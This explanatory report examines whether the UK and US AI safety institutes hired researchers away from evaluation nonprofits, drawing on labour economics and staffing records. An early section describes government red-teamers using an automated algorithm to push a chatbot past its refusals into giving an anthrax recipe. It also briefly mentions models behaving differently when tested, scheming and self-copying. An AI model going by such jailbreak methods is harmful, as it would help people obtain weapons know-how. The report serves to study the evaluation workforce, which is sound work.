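# Did government AI safety institutes draw staff away from nonprofit evaluation and research groups?

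## The state institutes, the nonprofits and the people both want to hire

Since 2023 several governments have set up institutes that test advanced AI systems and study the risks those systems pose. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), whose mission is to give governments a scientific understanding of those risks, is among the largest and best funded. The United States has a smaller counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). These institutes need people who can measure what an AI model can do and how it behaves, and such people are scarce. Before governments began hiring them, some already worked on AI safety, the effort to find and reduce the dangers of advanced AI, at small nonprofits, university groups and the companies that build the models.

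If the institutes drew staff away from the nonprofits, their hiring may not have increased the total amount of safety work. Suppose an institute hires ten researchers who would otherwise have spent the year testing models at a nonprofit, and nobody replaces them. The government gains ten safety researchers, but the total number stays the same. If the ten had instead come from writing advertising software, the total would rise by ten, though the institute's staff page would look the same.

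### What evaluating a model involves

An evaluator starts with a harm, such as a novice making a chemical weapon, works out what a model would have to do to contribute to it, and builds tasks to test whether the model can. DualChem, a chemistry test that Scale AI, a company that builds testing tools, developed with CAISI, gives an idea of the labour involved. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), experts put together 600 questions on subjects such as molecular design and synthesis procedures, and evaluators with doctoral-level training reviewed them. Scale's researchers wanted to measure "uplift", the help a model gives a person beyond what that person already knows. Earlier chemistry tests mostly used openly harmful requests, while DualChem uses ambiguous questions that a legitimate chemist might also ask.

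Scale then gave the test to about 30 frontier models (the most capable available). They generally answered about half the questions correctly, and the best answered about 67% correctly. The company's research lead was more surprised that models often identified a question as potentially dangerous and answered it anyway. Scale also had to keep the questions private, because a model trained on them could score well without having the ability the test is supposed to measure.

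Testing a model's safeguards is a different exercise. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes four AISI experts trying to get instructions for making anthrax out of a chatbot. When it refused their direct requests, they used their own algorithm to send it thousands of automated questions and prompts, and it eventually produced a list of materials and a step-by-step recipe. The institute's red team, the staff who play the attacker, needed about six hours to get hacking tips out of what was then OpenAI's newest chatbot. Writing an algorithm like the one in the anthrax test takes a good programmer who knows how language models react to strange inputs, and judging whether the recipe would work takes a biologist.

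Testing agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on a computer by themselves, takes still more engineering. One AISI test is a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would usually take a skilled human hacker about 20 hours. A test like that needs a network to attack, someone who knows how intruders move through one, and an estimate of how long a person would take. In December 2023 METR, a nonprofit that specialises in testing agents, offered a bounty for new tasks, with separate requests for ideas, detailed specifications and well-tested implementations. Five months later it was advertising for machine-learning engineers to build evaluations of how well AI can do AI research.

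Then the results need interpreting. A low score may mean that the model lacks the ability, that the testers gave it poor tools, or that it behaved differently because it recognised a test. AISI has researchers studying the last possibility. A newcomer also cannot learn this work from a manual alone. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency that houses CAISI, was still asking for public comments on a first draft of good practice when it published *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) in November 2026.

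An institute can spread these skills across a team, for example by hiring both a virologist and a software engineer. But it still needs people who have worked closely with frontier models and can design experiments on them, and AI companies pay the most to keep those people.

### How the British and American institutes began

The British institute started as a taskforce. CFG's *The global AI safety institute network, explained*, a 2024 overview by a European think tank, dates the appointment of its leadership to 18 June 2023. Its chair, the technology investor Ian Hogarth, wrote in a progress report that September (Frontier AI Taskforce, 2023) that when the taskforce began, its host department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, had roughly 1,500 civil servants and one frontier AI researcher, who had paused a PhD to take the job. Hogarth called the researchers he was recruiting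 "some of the hardest people to hire in the world", given the attention and money going into AI. He argued for hiring them anyway, because a neutral third party has to develop the tests if companies are not to be left judging their own work.

In November 2023 Rishi Sunak, then Prime Minister, announced the AI Safety Institute at a summit of world leaders at Bletchley Park. The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Kyle (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, said the new name better described what the team had always done. It worked on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and left freedom of speech and bias to others. He also gave it a new team to work on criminal misuse with the Home Office.

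The institute's research programme still covers the nonprofits' subjects, although its new name could suggest otherwise. In his statement, Kyle acknowledged that danger might come from the models themselves as well as from people misusing them. The AI Security Institute's *Equipping governments with a scientific understanding of the risks* lists among its research areas alignment (whether AI systems behave as their developers intend), control (how to oversee systems that don't behave as intended) and autonomy (whether AI systems could evade attempts to control them). Several of the nonprofits described below specialise in the same areas, so they and the institute are often looking for the same researchers.

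AISI tests leading models before and after their release. It has a budget of £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff, but no regulatory power. In July 2026, the Prime Minister divided the science department's functions among other departments and moved AISI into the Cabinet Office (Cabinet Office, *Machinery of Government changes*, 2026).

The American institute has had a rougher time. CFG dates the institute's first leadership appointment to 2 February 2024, when it was a new body inside NIST called the US AI Safety Institute. On 3 June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that it would become CAISI. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) made it the AI industry's main point of contact in the federal government. The centre would still do testing, making voluntary agreements with developers and leading unclassified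 evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, above all in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. But the department also told it to assess foreign AI systems and to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by other governments.

By October 2026 CAISI had a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). The name follows a September 2026 order from President Trump telling federal agencies to write "superintelligence" instead of "AI", according to Giella's *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (2026). The centre still receives only $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an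 Associated Press story from November. It also had no permanent leader, and two former officials said that its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. An employer this small and unsettled can hire fewer people than AISI, whether from nonprofits or elsewhere.

Australia, Canada, China, France, India, Japan and Singapore have formed similar institutes, and the European Union gave the task to its AI Office, which also enforces the AI Act.

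### The nonprofits and the other employers

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is the nonprofit whose work most resembles that of the state institutes. It studies the most advanced AI agents to find out whether their developers are on track to lose control of them. It began as ARC Evals, a team inside the Alignment Research Center, and announced its separation as a standalone nonprofit on 4 December 2023. It counted 2023 as its first full year of operation, which puts its start in 2022, before any of the institutes. By September 2023 it had worked with OpenAI and Anthropic to test, before release, whether their models could copy themselves and adapt without human help. It is funded by donations and takes no money from AI companies, though it uses free access to their models. It lists about 25 technical staff besides its leadership, so losing even two or three experienced people would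 be noticeable.

Such a move would also affect who can read the work. METR publishes its measurements for the public as well as for governments and companies. AISI publishes research too, but The New York Times reports that it shares much of it only with certain agencies and companies. The American centre had stopped publishing its research by November 2026, according to ABC News. In return, a researcher who joins AISI gets early access to unreleased models and direct contact with ministers.

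Redwood Research is older, and its entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, describes a project already under way in August 2021. Redwood studies the risks of powerful AI systems purposefully acting against their developers' interests. Redwood Research's *Pioneering threat assessment and mitigation for AI systems* credits the organisation with introducing the field of "AI control", which is now one of AISI's research areas. Redwood mostly develops methods and METR mostly takes measurements, but both need people who can run experiments on large models.

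The Center for AI Safety, which Dan Hendrycks leads, started in 2022. It does safety research, provides infrastructure for other researchers and gives policymakers technical advice. FAR.AI, also from 2022, studies how AI systems fail under deliberate attack, which is close to red teaming. Timaeus started in 2023, and its work is further from evaluation. Its researchers study how structure forms inside a neural network during training. A state institute would be less likely to hire them for a specific testing job, but they have the mathematical and machine-learning training that any research team wants.

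Apollo Research is no longer a nonprofit, though it often appears in lists of evaluation nonprofits. Since 2023 it has tested models for "scheming", which Apollo Research's *About Apollo* defines as advanced AI covertly pursuing misaligned objectives. It first operated under a fiscal sponsor, a charity that lends a project its own legal status. In January 2026 Apollo Research (2026) announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. Its leaders expected demand for their work to outgrow what a nonprofit could supply. They raised money from investors, began building a product that monitors AI agents, and bought the nonprofit's intellectual property at an outside valuation. Philanthropy still funds part of the research. A move from Apollo to a government therefore no longer counts as a departure from a nonprofit, as it would have before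 2026.

That company is recruiting hard. Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) announced a Washington office and further hiring rounds for research, policy and national security staff in the second half of the year. AISI also looks for national security experience, so the two compete for more than machine-learning researchers.

Universities also employ part of this pool. In 2023 Yarin Gal headed the Applied and Theoretical Machine Learning Group at Oxford, and David Krueger led a group on deep learning and alignment at Cambridge. The Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley is a similar group. University groups train many of the people other employers then try to hire. Academics can sometimes take a government post while keeping their university one, as Gal did.

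The richest employers are the frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all have safety teams, and a government cannot match their pay. AISI pays staff below its senior leaders at most £145,000 a year. The New York Times reports that many AISI staff gave up multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies for what some called a government "tour of duty".

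The nonprofits and the British government worked together from the start. In a September 2023 report, the Frontier AI Taskforce announced partnerships with ARC Evals and the Center for AI Safety, and said it would also engage with Redwood. In the same report, Hogarth wrote that his team included researchers with experience at Redwood and the Center for AI Safety, as well as at DeepMind, Microsoft and the Center for Human-Compatible AI. He did not say how many had come from each, or whether they had left those jobs to join him.

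## What would show that staff were drawn away

A complete list of Hogarth's recruits and their previous employers would show who had moved, but not what each of them would have done if the institute had never hired them, or whether anyone took the job they left. Both matter as much as the move itself.

Suppose Anna tests AI agents at an evaluation nonprofit and leaves for AISI. Her move is a relocation because she already worked on AI safety.

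Ben has just finished a doctorate in machine learning and has never worked on AI safety. The same nonprofit has offered him a job, and he would have taken it if AISI had not made him an offer too. This is a diversion even though Ben is new to the field, because he was about to join it anyway.

Carla writes software at a bank until the nonprofit hires her for Anna's old job. This is a backfill, since someone new to AI safety fills a place that the field lost to the institute. Nobody fills the job the nonprofit had offered Ben.

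Dev, a security engineer, would have stayed at a phone company if AISI had not hired him. He counts towards the net addition, the number of people who work on AI safety only because a state institute exists. Carla counts too, because her job opened up only when Anna left. AISI has hired three people, and the field has grown by two.

On a list of previous employers, only Anna looks like a loss to the nonprofit. Ben's entry gives his university, although the nonprofit lost him too. Anna's entry could also mislead. If she had already decided to leave for a trading firm before AISI made its offer, the nonprofit would have lost her anyway, and AISI would have kept her in AI safety. A previous job at Google DeepMind doesn't show whether the person worked on safety or on products. An academic who keeps a university post, like Yarin Gal, joins the institute only part-time. The offers that recruits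 turned down, and the plans they had before the institute approached them, would be better evidence than their CVs.

### Counting the people added

The same reasoning works for any number of recruits. Call the number of hires H. Let p be the share of them who would otherwise have worked on AI safety elsewhere, and let r be the share of the places they left or never took that newcomers backfilled. The institute's hiring then takes people out of H × p places at other employers, and H × p × (1 − r) of those places stay empty. Subtracting the empty places from the hires gives:

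net addition = H × (1 − p × (1 − r))

For Anna, Ben and Dev, H is 3, p is 2/3 and r is 1/2, which gives 2, the same answer as counting the people directly.

If every recruit would otherwise have worked on AI safety and nobody replaced any of them (p = 1, r = 0), the net addition is zero. If newcomers replaced them all (p = 1, r = 1), the net addition is H, the same as if the institute had hired only people from outside the field. An institute staffed entirely from nonprofits could therefore still enlarge the field by its full headcount. If p is zero, no recruit leaves a gap to fill, so r has no effect.

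The number of relocations does not directly measure p, because it includes people like Ben, who had not yet worked in the field, and leaves out someone like Anna who was headed to a trading firm.

The nonprofits' own loss needs a separate sum. If q is the share of recruits who would otherwise have been at a nonprofit, then:

loss to nonprofits = H × q × (1 − r)

In the example, the nonprofit has one fewer person than it would have had, because it has Carla instead of Anna and Ben. The field can therefore grow while a nonprofit as small as METR shrinks.

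The value of r may also differ between employers. A frontier lab with a long queue of applicants might replace a safety researcher within weeks, while a nonprofit might take a year. An average across all employers would then understate the nonprofits' loss. A nonprofit's recovery can also overstate the field's. If the nonprofit replaces Anna with someone from a frontier lab's safety team, it has filled its own vacancy but left one at the lab. The value of r also depends on when it is measured, because it is zero on the day Anna leaves and can only rise from there.

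### What happens to the job left behind

Carla came straight from a bank, so a single hire filled the post Anna left. Suppose instead that the nonprofit hires Elif from a university safety group, and the group replaces her with a physicist who had planned to go into finance. Economists and sociologists call this sequence a vacancy chain. When one employer in the field hires from another, the vacancy moves to the second employer. The chain ends when someone from outside the field takes the job, or when an employer leaves the post empty, abolishes it or divides its duties among the remaining staff.

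The effect on the field as a whole depends only on how the chain of replacements ends. If the university group never replaces Elif, AI safety is one person short, even though the nonprofit that lost Anna has a full staff. Hiring the physicist closes the gap only if she would otherwise have stayed out of AI safety. If she turned down another safety group to take the job, that group now has the vacancy.

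Such chains are common in the wider labour market. *Jobs and Matches* (Mercan and Schoefer, 2020) reports that employers classify 56% of their vacancies as replacements for people who quit. *New Jobs and Old Jobs*, also by Mercan and Schoefer, compares quits and hiring at individual workplaces, allowing for how much each workplace usually hired. One extra quit went with about 0.73 extra new hires, or 0.82 counting only workplaces where someone had quit. So ordinary employers refill most of the jobs that people leave. But these figures are not estimates of r, because a new hire at one workplace may have left a similar job at another.

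A steady headcount can hide many departures. Elsby, Gottfries and colleagues (2025) note in *Vacancy Chains* that American workplaces often report no net change in employment, sometimes for years, despite substantial turnover. The Philadelphia Fed's *Replacement Hiring Means Job Vacancies Beget More Vacancies* puts the average quit rate at workplaces with no net change at 3.2% a quarter, against about 6% across the labour market. A nonprofit whose headcount held steady while AISI was recruiting may therefore have lost several people and replaced them. Its headcount also wouldn't show whether it would have grown faster without AISI.

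How often a nonprofit can refill a job depends on whether it is short of money or qualified applicants. Suppose it has several good applicants for every salary it can pay. When Anna leaves, it can offer her job to someone it had turned away for lack of money, so r is close to 1. Now suppose it already has funded jobs it can't fill because too few applicants can do the work. Anna's departure adds another vacancy, so r is close to 0. The same reasoning applies to Ben's place.

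A nonprofit can have both problems at different levels of seniority. It may have plenty of applicants for junior jobs and almost none who have run an evaluation before. If Anna trained the juniors, the nonprofit could use her salary to hire another junior but not someone to train them.

Career advisers in the effective altruism movement, whose members try to do as much good as they can, have argued about replacement from the worker's point of view. Benjamin Todd's *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015), published by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, sets out the original argument. If a surgeon who performs 100 life-saving operations had not taken the job, another surgeon probably would have, so she makes less difference than the 100 operations suggest. MacAskill's *Replaceability, career choice, and making a difference* (2014) uses replaceability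 as one of four arguments for pursuing philanthropy through a lucrative career.

Someone could apply this to AI safety and argue that the nonprofit lost little when Anna left, because another person would take her job, but that replacement would also leave something behind. Todd (2012) had already pointed this out in the thesis *Which ethical careers make a difference?*, adding that a full account has to follow a chain of replacements and consider each step. This is the vacancy chain again, from the point of view of the person who starts it.

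80,000 Hours gave replaceability less weight by 2015. Todd wrote that the employer might find nobody else at the same salary, in which case the worker is not replaceable at all. Even if it did find someone, its first choice would probably do the job better, sometimes much better. The person who missed out is also free to do something useful elsewhere, with further effects that are hard to trace. He apologised for having presented "a misleadingly simple view" in the charity's early days, which may have put people off jobs at organisations that needed them, including his own.

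His point about quality also shows a weakness in the formula, which treats Carla as a full replacement for Anna. She may become one, but a newcomer who has never tested a frontier model will need time to learn to do what Anna could do when she left, so a nonprofit could refill every job and still produce less.

The argument can also mislead when applied to the state institutes' own jobs. If Anna turns AISI down, AISI will probably hire someone else, so her decision may change little. But asking whether AISI drew staff away means comparing its hiring with a world in which it hired nobody, where those jobs would not exist for a second choice to take.

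*Replaceability with differing priorities*, another critic's post on the EA Forum, argues that someone who takes a job that an equally suitable person would have filled may mostly be advancing the displaced person's priorities. If Carla gets Anna's old job and the runner-up goes to work on climate policy, freeing up the runner-up does nothing for AI safety. The charity's hiring may therefore have knock-on effects that fall entirely outside the field.

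80,000 Hours suggested that job applicants ask an employer what it would do if it could not hire them. Similarly, one could ask each nonprofit what it did after somebody left for a government institute, and how long that took.

### When the supply of specialists is slow to grow

Anna's departure affected only the employers along one chain, but a government that hires many specialists at once may also raise the pay that other employers must offer. Economists have long worried that public research spending crowds out companies' research in this way. In AI safety, crowding out would mean that government hiring reduced nonprofits' staff or output.

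David and Hall (2000), in *Heart of Darkness*, worked through the simplest case, in which the number of researchers is fixed. They wrote it as three equations:

L = L_P + L_G

G = w × L_G

w = f(L_P)

L is the total number of researchers, L_P the number in private jobs and L_G the number in government-funded ones. G is the government's research budget and w is the wage. The function f gives how much the last researcher hired is worth to private employers, which falls as they employ more.

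When the government raises its budget, it bids for more researchers and the wage goes up. Private employers then keep only the researchers whose work is worth the higher wage, and the rest go to the government. Combining the equations gives the size of the effect:

change in L_P for each extra unit of G = 1 / (f′ × L_G − w)

Here f′, the slope of f, is negative and the wage is positive, so the result is always negative, meaning that private employers lose researchers whenever the public budget grows. If "private" stands for nonprofits, universities and companies together, this is the case where p = 1 and r = 0.

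The model also shows why spending is a poor measure of crowding out. Private research spending can rise while the number of private researchers falls, because those who remain cost more. A nonprofit with a growing payroll could likewise be paying more for fewer people.

In the longer run, higher pay attracts graduates and immigrants. David and Hall found that this reduces the fall in the number of private researchers but does not eliminate it unless something else changes, such as public research making private researchers more productive. A burst of government hiring can also benefit other employers later, because they can hire the people who trained in response once the government cuts back.

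Goolsbee (1998), in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, looked for the predicted rise in pay. He related the wages of scientists and engineers from 1968 to 1994, as recorded in the Current Population Survey, a large American household survey, to federal spending on research and development (R&D). David and Hall report that he found a short-run elasticity of 0.22 (standard error 0.03), meaning that 10% more federal spending went with about 2.2% higher pay. They inferred a longer-run elasticity of about 0.10 from his other figures.

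The pattern across occupations makes the link more convincing. Forbes ASAP's *Rerouting the Pork Barrel* (1999) notes that pay rose for aeronautical, mechanical, metallurgical and electrical engineers, whose work depended on defence, but not for mining, civil, industrial and chemical engineers, whose work had little to do with it. In the build-up of 1980 to 1984, federal R&D spending rose by 11% as a share of national income. Romer's *Should the Government Subsidize Supply or Demand in the Market for Scientists* (2001) reports that Goolsbee's estimates imply this raised physicists' pay by 6.2% and aeronautical engineers' by 5%.

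Salaries make up most R&D spending, and government funding pushes them up, so Goolsbee concluded that the usual estimates of how well that funding works may be 30 to 50% too high. He also concluded that it crowds out private research, because even a computer maker with no federal contracts has to pay its electrical engineers more and can afford fewer of them. But he inferred the loss of private research from higher wages, and did not follow engineers from one employer to another.

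Romer argued that if the total number of scientists is fixed, the number cannot rise at every employer at once, because "things have to add up." He found that the American supply did grow, but unevenly. Between 1986 and 1995, the number of science and engineering doctorates going to US citizens rose from about 8,000 a year to around 10,000, while the number going to noncitizens doubled from 4,500 to 9,000. Immigration can therefore relieve a national shortage faster than schools and universities can. It does less to increase the number of AI safety researchers worldwide, because someone who leaves a safety group in Berkeley for AISI in London was already in the field.

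Romer also considered the defence that, even with a fixed number of scientists, such programmes might move them to more valuable projects, but he doubted that governments choose projects better than markets do. An AISI researcher with early access to unreleased models might still accomplish more than the same person could at a nonprofit, and counting staff would not measure that gain.

Later research has had mixed results. Lokshin and Mohnen (2013), in *Do R&D tax incentives lead to higher wages for R&D workers?*, studied Dutch companies from 1997 to 2004, when the government subsidised part of their research wages through the tax system. The elasticity of those wages with respect to the subsidised share was 0.2 in the short run and 0.24 in the long run. The subsidy went to companies, so the result is not directly comparable with Goolsbee's, but the effect was in the same direction and did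 not fade with time.

The main evidence against crowding out comes from *The Intellectual Spoils of War?* (Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen, 2019), which used data on 26 industries in OECD countries over 23 years and on French companies from 1980 to 2015. Governments may choose to fund industries that are already doing well or badly, which would distort a simple comparison. The paper therefore relied on changes in defence research budgets, which depend more on wars and politics than on an industry's prospects. Across the OECD, a 10% increase in government-funded R&D led companies to spend 5 to 6% more of their own money on R&D the following year. For individual French companies, the increase was about 1.2%.

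They suggest several reasons for this "crowding in". A company may use a publicly funded laboratory for its own projects, discoveries may help other firms in the industry, and a grant may help a company that cannot borrow. They also found that the number of research workers rose more than their pay did, possibly because workers could move in from other industries or countries. The employment result is weaker than the spending result because it rests mostly on simple correlations. The estimates based on defence budgets were too imprecise to rely on in either the OECD data or the French firm data.

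Even the stronger result is hard to apply to the state institutes. Moretti and colleagues studied public money that went to companies for research the companies did themselves. A nonprofit that loses Anna to AISI gets no such money unless the government also gives it a grant. It is closer to Goolsbee's computer maker, which competed with federally funded employers but received no federal money itself.

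How quickly the supply of AI safety researchers can grow is less clear. David and Hall noted that their assumption of a fixed workforce fits a narrow technical field better than a whole industry, at least in the short and medium term. In a rough calculation from Goolsbee's figures, which they called conjectural, they found that the elasticity of supply would have to exceed nine times the government's share of all researchers for the number of private researchers to grow in the long run. If a tenth of researchers worked for the government, a 10% rise in pay would have to attract over 9% more people. AI safety may manage this more easily than aeronautics did, because it can recruit people who already know machine learning without waiting for them to finish a degree, though experienced evaluators will still take years to develop.

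Pay probably matters less here than it did in Goolsbee's data. The federal government funded a large share of American research, so it could affect wages across a whole profession. AISI cannot match what AI companies already pay. Its hiring is therefore more likely to have hurt nonprofits by taking particular researchers than by raising the salaries they had to pay the rest of their staff.

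## Where the British institute's researchers came from

AISI began in June 2023 with one AI researcher and had more than 100 technical staff in 2026. It has publicly named the previous employers of only a few of them, mostly leaders, and those few came largely from AI companies and Oxford.

### How fast the technical staff grew

The institute has published its size irregularly. An early figure of 14 researchers comes from a written parliamentary answer, republished without a date on the website Parallel Parliament. It uses the name Frontier AI Taskforce, which the government introduced on 7 September 2023 and dropped that November, so the answer probably dates from that autumn. In his third progress report, *AI Safety Institute*, Hogarth (2024) counted 23 technical researchers in February 2024 and aimed for 50 to 60 by the end of the year. The AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report*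 (2024) put the number at over 30 in May.

| Date | Technical staff | Source |
|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | 1 | Frontier AI Taskforce |
| Autumn 2023 (probable date) | 14 | Parallel Parliament |
| February 2024 | 23 | Hogarth |
| May 2024 | over 30 | AI Security Institute |
| 2026 | over 100 | AI Security Institute |

The last two rows are well over a year apart, and most of the growth happened between them. The institute's November 2024 review, *The AI Safety Institute reflects on its first year*, gives the number of models it had tested (16) but not the number of people who tested them, so it doesn't show whether AISI was on course for 50 to 60.

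The February 2024 figure is also ambiguous, but it is probably a total. Hogarth wrote that the institute had "onboarded 23 technical researchers", which reads like a total, while the website's summary of the AI Security Institute's *Third progress report* describes them as 23 new researchers since October. Adding 23 people would have taken the team from 14 to as many as 37 in a few months. But the team's combined years of AI experience, which Hogarth also reported, rose by only 18 between November and January, which would be less than a year for each new researcher.

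The institute has around 250 staff in total, according to its job advert *Deputy Director, Talent & Operations*, which closed in April 2026 and still used the old name, AI Safety Institute. Perhaps 150 of them work in policy, operations, strategy and other non-technical jobs. The AI Security Institute says staff in these jobs come from the Prime Minister's office, the national security community, start-ups and large companies. An evaluation nonprofit would want few of them as researchers, so the technical count is more useful here. The New York Times reported "roughly 100 employees" in May 2026, which looks like the technical staff alone.

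Other figures can be more misleading. Two weeks after Hogarth reported 23 researchers, a minister's written answer, *Artificial Intelligence* (Bhatti, 2024), gave a figure of roughly 200 officials, but that included the department's AI Policy Directorate as well as the institute. One page on the AI Security Institute's website still listed "over 30 technical staff" beside a link to a review of 2025. Anyone relying on that page would conclude that the institute had not grown since May 2024.

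### What official records show about joiners and leavers

AISI grew from about 30 technical staff to more than 100, which took at least 70 hires, plus replacements for anyone who left. The number of replacements depends on how long people stay, and AISI recruits many of its technical staff for fixed terms.

British civil servants normally get their jobs through open competition. The Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) describes how AISI obtained an exception. In 2024 the institute told the Commission, which regulates this recruitment, that the specialists it wanted were used to going from application to starting work in about a week. The Commission responded with "class approvals", which let AISI appoint a small number of people to agreed types of role, after technical and behavioural interviews, without asking permission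 each time. The Commission publishes senior appointments made this way.

The Civil Service Commission's *Exceptions recorded under class/bulk approvals at and above Pay Band 2* (2025) is the nearest thing to an official list of recruits. It names 15 AISI appointees whom the department reported between April and October 2025, including heads of testing and alignment, research engineers, software engineers and a chief information security officer. All 15 had 24-month temporary appointments. The list gives their job titles but not their previous employers.

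The list also leaves out most junior staff. Pay Band 2 is a senior civil service grade. A high enough salary also qualifies someone for the list, which probably explains why it includes software engineers. When someone asked the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), then AISI's host, for its exceptional appointments in the summer of 2024, DSIT withheld the names of people below the senior grades as personal data in its *Response*. One entry reads only "Technical Staff (AI Safety Institute)". A similar DSIT *Response* said that many of the department's recent exceptions were for AISI's technical staff, but didn't give a number.

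An entry in these lists may not represent a new arrival. The Civil Service Commission's *Exceptions at and above Pay Band 2* (2026), which covers December 2025, includes a DSIT research scientist on a 24-month secondment who had received another exception within the previous year. Adding up entries would count such a person twice.

Fixed terms could make turnover high. If all 100 technical staff had 24-month posts and nobody extended, AISI would have to hire 50 people a year to stay the same size. Extensions would lower that number, but there is no official figure for how many staff leave each year. DSIT publishes the new employers of some senior officials, such as a Government Chief Technology Officer who left in December 2025, but these records would not show how many of AISI's researchers leave.

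### The recruits whose previous employers are known

Most of the named early recruits came from universities or AI companies. Yarin Gal joined from Oxford. David Krueger came from Cambridge and helped the Frontier AI Taskforce plan its research for about six months before returning to academia and advocacy. In October 2023, the taskforce announced that it had recruited Jade Leung, who had led OpenAI's work on the governance of advanced AI, and Rumman Chowdhury, chief executive of Humane Intelligence. Chowdhury had helped lead a large public exercise in attacking AI models that year. By February 2024, she and the institute had agreed to find other ways of working together.

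That February, Hogarth announced two more research directors. Geoffrey Irving had led Google DeepMind's Scalable Alignment Team, which worked on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AI that would match people across most tasks). Chris Summerfield was a professor of cognitive neuroscience at Oxford, where he still leads a laboratory.

The researchers named as moving from nonprofits did so temporarily. In a September 2023 report, the Frontier AI Taskforce said that Divya Siddarth and Saffron Huang, who co-founded the nonprofit Collective Intelligence Project, would join on secondment to develop tests of AI's effects on society. Because a secondment is a loan, the nonprofit could expect them back. The report also listed Paul Christiano, co-founder of the Alignment Research Center, where METR began, as a member of the advisory board, a role that can be combined with a full-time job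 elsewhere.

The progress reports give origins for at most four of the 23 researchers in February 2024, or about 17%. Leung and Irving came from AI companies and already worked on making advanced AI safe, so they clearly count as relocations. The two professors, Gal and Summerfield, came from Oxford and are harder to classify. Hogarth wrote that Summerfield had been "thinking about these problems for a long time" and had collaborated with DeepMind since its early days, but this doesn't establish that AI safety was already his job.

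The backgrounds of later recruits are even less well documented. The AI Security Institute's leadership page lists Pawan Mudigonda, a research director who had been a research scientist at Google DeepMind. The New York Times reports that Xander Davies, head of the red team, went to Harvard and chose AISI over a technology job in San Francisco. With Summerfield, that makes three people with known backgrounds out of more than 100 technical staff in 2026, or less than 3%. A search of personal websites would raise both percentages, probably by a lot.

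Sources describe the other recruits only in general terms, and they mention nonprofits less often as the institute grows. Its September 2023 report named Redwood and the Center for AI Safety. A 2024 recruitment advert, copied by the jobs site Jobijoba, instead listed OpenAI, Google DeepMind, start-ups, the British government, Oxford and Cambridge. TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) reported that the institute had "poached big-name researchers" from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. A minister's answer that year, on Parallel Parliament's page *Artificial Intelligence*, added Anthropic. The New York Times mentioned intelligence agencies, academia and technology companies.

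Publicity is a more likely explanation for this than AISI coming to rely less on nonprofits. A minister who wants to impress Parliament has more reason to mention OpenAI than Redwood, which few members will have heard of. On its current page, the institute still says that its technical staff have experience in "industry, academic and nonprofit labs".

The institute also recruits in ways that reach people who already work on AI safety. The 2026 advert for a deputy director at the AI Safety Institute said that its recruiters look for researchers and engineers from frontier AI companies and for "builders from startups", but it also put the new deputy director in charge of the institute's presence at conferences and in the AI safety community. In October 2023, Hogarth wrote in his second Frontier AI Taskforce report that AI researchers had been telling their contacts to join, and such word of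 mouth tends to reach people who are already in the field.

### How to trace the rest

The institute's research papers are a starting point for tracing where the other recruits came from. They list authors' names and usually their affiliations, which help exclude collaborators who work elsewhere. Staff biographies, personal websites and professional profiles often give earlier jobs with dates. Older papers can be used to check this history, because authors normally state their employer at the time. If a researcher's papers list a nonprofit as their employer one year and AISI the next, the researcher probably moved in between, though papers can appear months after the work is finished.

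A researcher's previous employer is not enough to show whether a move to AISI added someone to the safety field. According to his biography, Mudigonda belonged to the team behind AlphaEvolve, a DeepMind system that designs algorithms. On that description he was not working on safety, so his move may have added someone to the field, while Irving's move from the same company did not. A careful trace would record what each person did in their last job before AISI, whether they kept that job, as Gal did, and whether the new post is full-time, part-time or a secondment.

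Nonprofits' own records can include people the papers miss. Archived staff pages show who used to work at a nonprofit, and some organisations report where people went. GovAI, a nonprofit that studies AI governance, wrote in its annual report for 2025 that alumni of its programmes had gone on to AISI, Google DeepMind and the US Senate, but it didn't say how many went to each. People in a training programme leave when it ends, so their departures are weaker evidence of a loss than resignations from permanent jobs.

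The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) names more than 40 contributors. The institute's announcements and leadership page give previous employers for three of them: Leung from OpenAI, Irving from Google DeepMind and Summerfield from Oxford. A fourth, Nate Burnikell, has been with the institute since it began, but his biography doesn't say where he worked before. He is its chief strategy officer, so not all the contributors are technical staff.

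Official sources trace at most 7% of the contributors. None of the three people traced came from a nonprofit, but some of the rest of the 40 may have. From official sources alone, the share who came from nonprofits could be anywhere from zero to over 90%. The next step would be to search for each remaining person individually and report how many still could not be placed.

Even a thorough search would find leaders, who get announcements and interviews, more easily than software engineers who write no papers and may leave almost no public record. AISI recruited several of its leaders from AI companies, so a search that found mostly leaders would overstate those companies' share if junior staff came mainly from universities and nonprofits. A search that used only the current version of AISI's leadership page would also miss Irving, who is no longer listed there.

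Descriptions of staff experience can mislead in a different way. Irving had worked at Google Brain and OpenAI before DeepMind, so a list of organisations where staff have "experience" could include all three because of him alone. He and Leung alone would justify a claim to have senior alumni of both OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Similarly, the five organisations in the September 2023 report could represent five people or two. Someone with experience at Redwood might have worked there for three months, years earlier, and joined the taskforce from a software company.

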